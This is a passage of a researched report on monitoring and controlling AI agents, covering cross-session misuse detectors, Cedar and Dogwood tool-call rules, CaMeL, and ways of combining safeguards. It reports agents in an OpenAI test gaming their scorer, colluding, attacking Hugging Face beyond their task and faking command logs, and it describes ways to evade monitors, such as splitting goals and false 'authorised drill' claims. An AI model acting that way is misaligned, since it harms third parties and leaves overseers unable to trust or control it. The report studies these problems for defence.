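Too many alarms can also make reviewers less careful. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may carry out an action. In a test with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

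The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than with their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval. A security analyst who receives a few alerts with evidence attached may do much better.

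Still, the decline suggests that false alarms can reduce the recall of the whole system. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions but tired reviewers dismiss half of the true alarms, the company acts on 47.5% of harmful sessions.

### Privacy and Private Safety Processing

A session monitor may have to read contracts, medical records or unpublished research to find a few signs of misuse. When a company monitors its own agents, as Snowflake does, the data can stay inside the company, although employees may not like having their work reviewed. Privacy is a bigger problem when the AI developer runs the monitor, because the developer then has to process its customers' confidential data.

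Many business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer discards prompts and replies after processing them. A safety system can still check each request as it arrives, including any earlier turns in the prompt. But once the developer has discarded the data, the system can't recover evidence that the harness dropped when shortening the history or that was in other requests.

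Anthropic first dealt with this problem by storing the data itself. Under its policy *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect in June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers that previously had zero data retention. Staff can't read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access.

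Some customers objected. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, one of the affected models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its private questions.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. It works as follows:

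1. The customer's prompts and replies stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned an option that uses its own storage, encrypted with keys that the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together, looking for patterns that a check of one interaction could miss. These include an agent that continues to act after the user has told it to stop.
3. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the content. The customer receives the full alert.
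4. The customer investigates using its own records. It can share information with OpenAI if it wants to explain legitimate work or appeal against a decision.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

According to its current documentation, OpenAI offers the system with either customer-controlled storage or encrypted storage on OpenAI's infrastructure. With the second option, OpenAI's staff don't review the content unless the law requires it. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for certain models. It can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

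Even when staff can't see the content, software has to unlock it to scan it, wherever it is stored, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. An attacker could steal stored logs, or a court could demand them. The article also criticises both developers for not publishing independent audits of their designs, but it appeared before OpenAI released a technical white paper on the system. OpenAI is now testing a further protection called private inference. Metz's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that this would hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its models process them.

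Anthropic has since adopted a similar approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store their data in their own cloud accounts. According to Metz, who reported on the release of an early version in November 2026, Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a problem, Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the related conversations.

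These systems are better suited to investigating misuse than to stopping an action in progress. Snowflake, which helped OpenAI design Private Safety Processing, describes the system's reviews as offline, meaning they aren't part of handling a request. In the payment example, the money could be gone before the alert arrived. OpenAI's announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate.

Sending alerts to customers gives them the work of reviewing those alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. But customers can also recognise false alarms more easily, because they know what their employees are allowed to do. The company in the payment example can look up an approval or call the supplier, which OpenAI cannot do. For this reason, Snowflake plans to combine OpenAI's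 alerts with information about roles and permissions from its own detector.

This arrangement works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the full alert then goes to the person responsible. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives. But if harmful sessions are rare, many of those alerts will probably be false, and OpenAI can't check the conversation unless the customer shares it. An honest customer might have to reveal some confidential data to show that OpenAI made a mistake.

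## Goals spread over several sessions, accounts or agents

A session monitor can only connect steps that appear in the trace it reads. Two employees could divide the payment example between them. On Monday, one asks for the large unpaid invoices, changes a supplier's account number and has the agent draft the confirmation (turns 1 to 4). On Thursday, a colleague marks that supplier's invoice urgent and releases the payment (turns 5 and 6). Neither day's trace contains both the account change and the payment. The colleague may not be an accomplice, since an honest clerk paying the bills that are due would also complete the theft.

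One person could also divide the steps between several sessions or accounts, and cooperating agents can divide a goal among themselves. Because an agent normally starts each session with an empty context, something outside the sessions has to carry the earlier results forward. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists several things that can do this, including an agent's long-term memory, a shared file, a database record and the attacker's own collection of answers. In the payment example, the company's ledger carries the results, so the company can look there for the connection between the steps. If a user collects harmless-looking pieces and assembles them at home, the operator has to reconstruct the connection from the sessions.

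*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested whether splitting a goal across sessions helps an attacker. It divided two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps. Nine models received the steps in a single prompt, in successive turns of one session, or in a new session for each step, with 20 runs of each combination. A run succeeded if it produced at least half of the listed items the goal required. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% with successive turns in one session and 37.4% with separate sessions. Splitting made little difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

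### Magnet: an inventory for each user

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory of what agents have already produced for each user. It works as follows:

1. Experts choose which attacks to look for and list the components that each one needs. A phishing attack, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions.
2. For each session $j$, a language model reads the agent's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks which components they contain. The result is a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$.
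3. Magnet combines the rows into one inventory, $V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots$, where $\lor$ means "or". A component enters the inventory the first time it appears and stays there.
4. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components of any one attack.

For the payment example, the components could be a list of large invoices, a changed account number, an urgency flag and a released payment. If one thief did everything in two sessions, the rows would be $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, and the inventory would be complete. If two employees did one session each, each inventory would contain only two of the four components. A threshold of 75% would then miss both people. Lowering it to 50% would catch them, but it would also flag much of the accounts department.

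Magnet ignores the user's messages because a user can invent a respectable reason for any request, while the agent's output is harder to disguise. But the output doesn't show whether the user had permission, so Magnet could flag authorised security testers, as Snowflake's detector did.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. They balanced the attacks with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and with failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with a detector that checks each session separately and a "compression" detector that picks the 20 messages most similar to known attacks and checks those together. All three used the same language model.

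| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0 |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% (calculated from recall and F1) | 84.0 |

These percentages fit a test with 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. If so, Magnet would have caught 126 attacks, the compression detector 121 and the single-session detector 75. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector. Magnet would also have wrongly flagged six harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, most of its flags would be false if harmful users are rare.

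Another test copied the messages from one session of an attack up to 25 times, to see whether repetition could push other evidence out of the compression detector's 20 places. That detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% overall, but reached 71% with 15 copies. Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%. Duplicates can't remove anything from Magnet's inventory, so the variation in its recall probably comes from the language model marking components inconsistently. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the detectors, although according to the paper's introduction it weakened compression.

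The test covers only two kinds of harm, and each attacker uses a single account. Magnet also can't detect an attack that the experts haven't listed.

### Keeping the most unusual messages

Azarafrooz's method stores a selection of user messages instead of a list of components. It needs a written policy for the agent, but no list of attacks:

1. A language model reads the policy and writes example messages that comply with it. Software turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these embeddings.
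2. The monitor scores each new user message, with embedding $x$, by its distance from the compliant examples:

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\mathsf{T}}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

3. If $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which about 90% of the compliant examples fall below, the monitor stores the message with the weight $s(x) - \tau$. It discards the rest.
4. The monitor has 50 slots. When they are full, it merges two similar entries and keeps the text of the one with more weight at the front.
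5. A language model reads one message from each slot, starting with the heaviest, and decides whether they add up to an attack.

This method suits attacks that contain at least a few unusual messages. "Release the payment" is an expected message under a payment agent's policy, so the monitor would probably discard it even if it were part of an attack.

Azarafrooz's benchmark contains 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.7 had up to six attempts to reword each session that a single-session judge had flagged so that it would get past the judge. The rewording kept details such as file names and web addresses, so the links between sessions remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the verdict in every design.

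| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary histories flagged | Attack-like harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message from all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Stored messages only | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Giving the model every message didn't solve the problem. On the reworded attacks, it found five of the 12 that the single-session judge missed, but missed six that the judge caught. The longest history used about 15% of the model's context window, so no evidence was cut off. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the large amount of harmless text around each attack and to the rewording, which presented the work as authorised.

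The selected messages gave better results, but the reason is unclear. The attack histories had between 22 and 40 messages, so a monitor with 50 slots never had to merge any. The improvement must come from discarding ordinary messages, the new order, or the different instructions given to the model. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the effect of the instructions is unknown. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 26 attacks. The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 86% for 19 of 26 attacks and 32% to 68% for 13 of 26. The rewording was aimed at the single-session judge, so an attacker who targeted the selection method might do better. Because the model gave one verdict on each whole history, the results don't show whether a warning would have come in time.

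Isak and Dressman based their compression detector on Azarafrooz's method, but theirs has fewer slots and selects messages differently. Magnet's small lead over their detector is therefore not a direct measure of how Magnet compares with Azarafrooz's method.

A monitor that reads many sessions together also gives attackers a new target. Messages that look harmless separately can form an instruction to the monitor when it reads them in sequence. A user can also end by claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill. Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed if the monitor withdraws its alert because of this claim.

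### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into the computer systems of companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Its software divided each attack into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, tracked progress and combined the results from multiple sessions. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

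A monitor watching a single session could have seen network scans, password tests and the claim to be a security firm. In some sessions, it could probably have seen more. In one operation Anthropic describes, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the data by its intelligence value. Few legitimate tasks combine these steps, although an authorised penetration test might include some of them.

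A single session also couldn't show the size of the campaign. A security firm might plausibly ask to scan one network, but thousands of requests, at several per second, against many organisations at once are harder to explain. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days working out the attack's full extent and banned accounts as it found them, so the first detection didn't immediately expose the other accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked them.

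### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents pursued a harmful goal that no person had given them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact through a service for installing software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

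Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

Monitoring a single session could have revealed a lot here, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Comparing an agent's actions with its assignment would have produced plenty of evidence without linking 700 traces.

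Other evidence was spread across several traces. OpenAI reports that on July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. An agent that later used one of these credentials could skip the search, so its trace would contain only part of the attack. METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Without the agent's reasoning or the group's messages, such a run might look like an ordinary failed task.

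Some of the traces were also inaccurate, and reading more sessions together doesn't correct that. Agents developed a way to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran, and METR found small-scale examples of this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so it took the service offline and added restrictions. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

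A monitor that covered all the agents might have revealed the scale sooner, but someone would still have had to stop the run. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. In its investigation, METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### What a longer memory costs

To catch the two employees in the split payment example, the company has to decide which sessions belong together.

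| Group sessions by | Does one group contain both halves? | What else the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Employee login | No | That employee's other work |
| Device or network address | Only if the employees share it | Possibly the whole office's work |
| Supplier | Yes | Every honest change and payment for that supplier |
| Payment agent | Yes | All accounts-payable work |

Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices, login tokens or network addresses, which are harder to vary than user IDs. They haven't tested this. Linking accounts this way could expose one thief with two accounts, but not two employees who use their own laptops. Grouping by supplier works better for the two employees because both have to use the same supplier record.

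A longer memory also produces more innocent matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company changes the bank details of 200 suppliers a year and pays every supplier monthly. A change and a payment for the same supplier might fall within one session ten times a year, but a payment would follow almost all 200 changes within 30 days. Looking only for cases that involve two employees wouldn't narrow the search, because many companies deliberately have different people change records and make payments. The split theft therefore looks more like normal practice than the original did.

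Magnet's permanent inventory has a similar problem. Suppose each of the four payment components has a 5% chance of appearing in any session of an honest clerk, independently of the others. The chance that one session contains all four is about six in a million. After $n$ sessions, the chance that the inventory is complete is

$$(1 - 0.95^n)^4$$

That is about 17% after 20 sessions and 98% after 100. The company could delete components after a month, but a patient thief could wait longer. A rule that counts events within a session is even easier to avoid, because the count restarts each session.

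A longer memory requires the operator to keep more information, which adds to the privacy risks of monitoring. Magnet could keep only its ones and zeros, which reveal less than a transcript, but a reviewer would then have no text to check a flag against. Azarafrooz's monitor keeps the original messages, so confidential text remains stored after the session ends. Either way, the operator builds up a record of a person's work over weeks or months. If the operator deletes the text after 30 days, it can no longer compare the wording of sessions two months apart.

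Shared accounts make the results harder to interpret. If the whole accounts department used one login, Magnet would put both halves of the theft in the same inventory. But ten honest clerks with ten sessions each would probably complete that inventory too, and a flag would identify only the login. Similarly, before the Hugging Face incident, many agents at OpenAI used one credential for the software service, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had acted. OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads in early July, after agents had used it to gain administrator access.

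## Action-level controls and how they combine with the other safeguards

In the split payment example, a monitor has to connect Monday's change of account number with Thursday's payment before it can suspect a theft. The company can avoid that problem with an action-level control, a rule enforced outside the model that permits or forbids a tool call. If the payment tool blocks payments to a new account until a second person has confirmed the number, the theft fails even if nobody has detected it.

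### Rules on a single tool call

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security rules belong between the model and its tools, because a planted instruction can change which tool calls the model attempts but not which ones software outside the model allows.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each request against the operator's rules before the tool receives it, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March.

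Operators can write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A Cedar rule is stateless, meaning that it considers only the current request. It can refer to:

- the **principal**, the user or system making the request
- the **action**, which in AgentCore is a call to a particular tool
- the **resource** that the request is addressed to, here the gateway
- the **context**, which includes the inputs to the tool.

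The payment company could permit anyone in the accounts department to call the payment tool for amounts up to $20,000. The gateway denies every request that no rule permits, so a new tool is unavailable until someone writes a rule for it. A "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. If a user is never allowed to call a tool, the gateway also omits it from the agent's list of tools.

A sample rule from AWS lets an online shop's agent apply a bulk discount if the customer has Platinum status and is ordering at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. The rule will deny the discount if the model enters 40 items, but if the customer wants 40 and the model enters 60, the rule can't detect the mistake.

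Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. These limits let software translate its rules into formulas and prove things about them. AWS's analysis can detect a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to have Gold and Platinum status at once. It can also detect that a rule permitting refunds under $100 has no effect because another rule forbids all refunds under $500. If an operator edits the discount rule so that it excludes limited-edition products only in orders of more than 200, the analysis reports that the new version is more permissive. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, even though the new condition looks stricter.

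### Rules over a sequence of calls

A stateless rule applies the same decision to a request to release a payment whether or not the agent has just changed the supplier's account number. At the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. AgentCore records an event when the gateway authorises a request, when a tool returns a result, and when a call fails or the gateway denies it. AWS calls rules that refer to these events temporal policies.

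AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule for an agent that sells shares. The table takes it clause by clause.

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `permit`, with the action `"SellShares"` | The rule can permit a call to the share-selling tool. It doesn't restrict who makes the call. |
| `when temporal` | The condition that follows refers to the session's history. |
| `formerly within 1h` | A matching event happened during the past hour. |
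| `"ApproveSale"::response` | The event is a completed call to the approval tool. A denied or failed call doesn't count. |
| `eventResource: resource` | The approval went through the same gateway as the sale. |
| `input.stock: context.input.stock` | The approval was for the same stock. |
| `input.shares: context.input.shares` | The approval was for the same number of shares. |
| `output.approved: true` | The approval tool answered yes. |

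Suppose the tool approves a sale of 100 shares in one company at 10:00. The agent can make that sale at 10:30, but it can't sell 200 shares, sell a different stock, or wait until 11:05. But it can sell 100 shares at 10:30 and another 100 at 10:40, because both requests match the approval and the rule doesn't make the approval expire after one use.

The `since` operator can fix this. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a rule that permits a transfer of funds only if no other transfer has gone through since the latest approval. After each completed transfer, the agent needs a new approval to make another.

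The `count` operator limits how often something happens. In AWS's example, the agent can make three transfers in any five minutes, and the gateway denies the fourth. The `sum` operator limits a running total. With a threshold of 3,000 and transfers of 1,000 each, the gateway allows the first two and denies the third, because the total includes the current request and would reach 3,000.

Small differences in a rule's wording matter because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers simultaneously under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed when each is checked, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third because it brings the total to $6,000. The one-use approval seems to have the same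 weakness, since it checks for completed transfers and so could let two simultaneous requests use the same approval.

### Where sequence rules fall short

AgentCore limits each temporal condition to the past 24 hours and each policy to three temporal operators. The history covers only one session, and the operator's application assigns each request to a session by sending an identifier with it. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AgentCore combines the identifier with the user's identity, so one user can't rely on an approval from another user's session. But a new session starts with an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller who chooses the identifier.

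Another drawback is that operators lose Cedar's formal analysis. InfoQ reports that the analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and that this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Operators have to find mistakes in these rules by reading and testing them.

Such mistakes are easy to make. The same AWS article on securing agents describes a banking agent that must have a recent market price before it trades, keep its total trades in a session below $60,000, and get an adviser's approval for any trade over $25,000. The article writes each requirement as a separate "permit" rule, but under Dogwood's logic, a request needs only one matching permit if no rule forbids it. Taken literally, the rules would allow a $30,000 trade without approval as long as the agent had just looked up the price. The rule for the $60,000 cap also adds up amounts from price lookups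 instead of trades. To enforce all the requirements, the operator would have to combine them in one permit or write them as "forbid" rules.

AWS has since released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to check rules for agents. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures and records, and Greenlight then flags conflicts. Before accepting a change, the operator can see which recorded tool calls the change would have blocked. Approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to a sandbox. It is unclear whether the reasoning covers Dogwood's temporal conditions.

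### A second person's approval in the payment example

The payment company wants someone other than the user to confirm a new account number before any money goes to it. Suppose the agent has a tool called "GetApproval", which looks up the confirmation in a system that the user can't edit. A first attempt at the rule might look for a change that nobody has confirmed:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReleasePayment",
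  resource
)
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"GetApproval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.supplier: context.input.supplier,
    output.approved: true
  }
  since within 24h
  AgentCore::Action::"ChangeBankDetails"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.supplier: context.input.supplier
  }
};
```

The gateway denies a payment if the supplier's bank details changed in the past 24 hours and the agent hasn't retrieved an approval since. This stops the original six-turn theft. But a thief can wait until the change is more than 24 hours old or release the payment in a new session. The split theft gets through for both reasons, because it changes the details on Monday and releases the payment in a new session on Thursday.

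The company could instead permit a payment only if the agent has retrieved an approval for the supplier in the past 24 hours and hasn't changed the bank details since. The table compares the two versions, assuming that the first is paired with another rule that permits ordinary payments.

| What the session's history contains | Rule that looks for an unconfirmed change | Rule that requires an approval |
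|---|---|---|
| A change and no approval | Deny | Deny |
| A change, then an approval | Allow | Allow |
| An approval, then a change | Deny | Deny |
| A change 25 hours ago and no approval | Allow | Deny |
| Nothing, because the session is new | Allow | Deny |

When the history is missing, a rule that blocks a payment only if it finds a bad event will let the payment through, while a rule that requires a good event, such as an approval, will stop it. The stricter rule makes the agent look up an approval before every payment, even to a supplier whose account hasn't changed in years. This adds little delay, because the approval system can confirm an old account number immediately.

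The approval should also cover a particular account number, just as the share-sale rule covers a particular number of shares. Otherwise someone could change the account number through another system after the approval, and the agent's history wouldn't contain the change. It would be safer still to store the confirmation in the supplier's record and have the payment system check it, because the check would then apply to every session and employee.

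The approver's identity needs a separate check. AWS points out that `count` counts events, not people, so a rule requiring two approvals would accept two from the same person. According to InfoQ, the open-source version of Dogwood has an operator that counts distinct values, but the simplest solution is for the approval system to reject approvals from whoever requested the change.

This control protects the company in both versions of the payment example because the approver calls the supplier on the number already on file. In the harmful version, the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, and the approver blocks the payment. In the harmless version, the supplier confirms the change and the payment goes out, perhaps a day late. The call also protects an honest clerk who received a forged letter about new bank details. The control fails if the approver is an accomplice or approves the change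 without calling. The second is a real risk because users readily accept permission prompts.

### Controlling where data may flow

Some harms come from an agent combining data it is allowed to read with a tool it is allowed to use. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* mentions a rule that denies calls to outside services once a session has accessed sensitive data. The rule prevents leaks, but it also stops the agent from sending a harmless email after reading one confidential file.

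CaMeL, a system from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies such restrictions to individual pieces of data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. This model never reads the tools' results, so text planted in them can't affect the program.
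2. An interpreter runs the program. If the program needs information from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, a quarantined model extracts it. The quarantined model can't call any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against the operator's policies.

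In the injection version of the payment example, where the clerk asks only for a summary, CaMeL's program reads the invoices and summarises them. It contains no step that changes bank details, and the instruction hidden in an invoice can't add one.

The labels matter when the program contains a dangerous step. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the program takes the account number from the invoice itself. An attacker can redirect the money by printing a different number on the invoice, without giving the agent any instruction. A policy can prevent this by requiring the account number to come from the supplier's record.

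Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of office tasks with planted instructions. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security (the first version reported 67%), while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The proof covers attacks that would make the agent break a stated policy. CaMeL doesn't prevent a planted sentence from making a summary misleading, and someone still has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

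*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further with Fides, a system that labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Fides can also hide untrusted data from the planning model and reveal it selectively, so the agent can do more kinds of tasks securely.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text couldn't add steps to the plan, but a deceptive screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

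CaMeL trusts the user, so it offers little protection against the thief in the payment example. It builds its program from the thief's requests, and the account number at turn 3 also comes from the thief. The company would need a policy that an account number from an employee isn't enough for a payment, which is the same as the approval rule.

### Unlisted goals and permitted steps

All these controls enforce rules that someone has listed. Let $L$ be the set of traces that satisfy every rule. Controls that work perfectly stop every trace outside $L$ and allow every trace inside it, so the agent can still reach a harmful goal if some trace in $L$ leads to it.

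For example, suppose the company requires approval for changes to an existing supplier's bank details but forgets to require it for new suppliers. A thief can add a fictitious supplier with the thief's own account number, enter an invoice and pay it. Accounts staff need all three actions for their jobs, and no rule restricts doing them together. The company can close this gap once somebody notices it, but any other unnoticed gap would still let a thief through. OpenAI's long-running model found such a gap when it split a login token into fragments, because the scanner detected only complete tokens.

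Narrow permissions give an agent fewer ways to pursue an unwanted goal. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, thinks an agent working for an employee should have at most the employee's own permissions, and often fewer. That limit would keep the payment agent out of medical records but wouldn't stop the theft, which uses only permissions that an accounts clerk needs.

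This limit applies to AWS's claims for Greenlight. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports AWS's claim that mathematical logic leaves no way for an agent to "break a specified rule". Even if AWS is right, the claim covers only rules that someone has specified. Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past behaviour, which could reveal unwritten customs. But if people at the company have always paid new accounts without calling the supplier, that will look normal in the records.

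A gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can reach the payment system by another route, such as a script with its own password, the rules don't apply. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents on several clouds and platforms, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together.

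The strongest argument for action-level controls is that they can prevent harm without anyone identifying the goal. The approval rule gives the same protection whether a thief supplied the wrong account number, an invoice contained a planted instruction, or the agent copied a number from the wrong line. A monitor would need different evidence for each case. A spending limit is cruder but more general, because it caps the loss from any cause, including ones the company hasn't imagined.

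### Combining the safeguards on one tool call

The combination works best if each safeguard is used for what it detects well. AgentCore already lets operators combine rules with scores from Bedrock's guardrails, the filters that include denied topics. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced this feature in June. The gateway can run guardrail checks on the inputs to each tool call and on the results of authorised calls, neither of which the standard guardrail on a conversation covers. As Jinno explains, developers previously had to write code to compare a score with a threshold. Now they can put the threshold in a Cedar rule, and the gateway runs the check and makes the decision.

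One sample AWS policy permits a transfer if the running total stays below 60,000, the guardrail finds no account number in the text of the request, and the user isn't in a blocked group. The payment company's agent has to handle account numbers, so the company couldn't use the account number check, but it could replace that check with a guardrail score for planted instructions.

A rule always gives the same answer for the same score, but the score comes from a classifier and can be wrong. If the classifier misses a planted instruction in an invoice, the rule will treat the invoice as safe. Formal analysis can't find that error because it checks only the rule's logic.

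A session monitor can then judge what no rule mentions. The following procedure is one way to arrange the checks on a single tool call:

1. **Score the content.** A guardrail checks the text of the call, and any document it relies on, for planted instructions or forbidden material.
2. **Apply the rules.** The gateway considers the user, the tool, the inputs, the session's history and the guardrail's scores. If a rule forbids the call outright, the procedure ends there.
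3. **Run the session monitor.** If the call would change a record, send something out or spend money, the monitor reads the trace and scores the goal that the session is working toward. Simple lookups can skip this step.
4. **Decide.** The harness combines the results and allows the call, asks for approval, pauses the session or blocks the call.

| Result of the rules | Monitor's score | Decision |
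|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outright | Not needed | **Block:** the tool doesn't run |
| Permitted only with an approval that is missing | Low | **Ask:** the call waits for an authorised person |
| Permitted | Low | **Allow:** the tool runs |
| Permitted, or approval missing | High | **Pause:** the whole session waits for a reviewer |

Asking gets an approver's answer to a specific question, such as whether the supplier has changed banks. Pausing gives a reviewer time to read the trace and work out what is going on, which takes longer. The reviewer also shouldn't be the user if the user is a suspect. OpenAI's pausing monitor has this problem in the payment example.

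AgentCore's rules return only "allow" or "deny", so the operator's own software has to handle the other two decisions. That software can build "ask" from a denial. The gateway denies the payment, the harness requests an approval, and the agent retries once the approval is in the session's history.

The monitor should be able to make the decision stricter but not more lenient. It is a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so a false claim that the session is an authorised drill might lower its score. If a low score could override a missing approval, an attacker could get past the approval rule just by deceiving the monitor.

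In the payment example, the procedure skips the monitor at turns 1 and 2, where the agent only looks things up. At turn 3, the company might record the monitor's score but allow the change of account number, because it can still reverse the change. At turn 6, the agent is about to send money without approval. If the monitor's score is below the threshold, the system asks the approver, who calls the supplier. If the score is above it, the session pauses and the reviewer calls the supplier instead. The steps are the same for the thief and the honest clerk until the supplier answers.

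The monitor is more useful where the rules don't forbid an action. If the agent drifts from matching invoices to deleting supplier records, the rules may allow the deletions because clerks sometimes need them. The monitor can compare the deletions with the clerk's request and pause the session if they don't fit.

The company also has to decide what happens when a check fails to run. If the monitor times out before a payment, the payment should probably wait. If the guardrail times out during a search for invoices, letting the search continue may do little harm. Operators can first test the rules in an AgentCore mode that records policy decisions without enforcing them.

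### How miss rates combine

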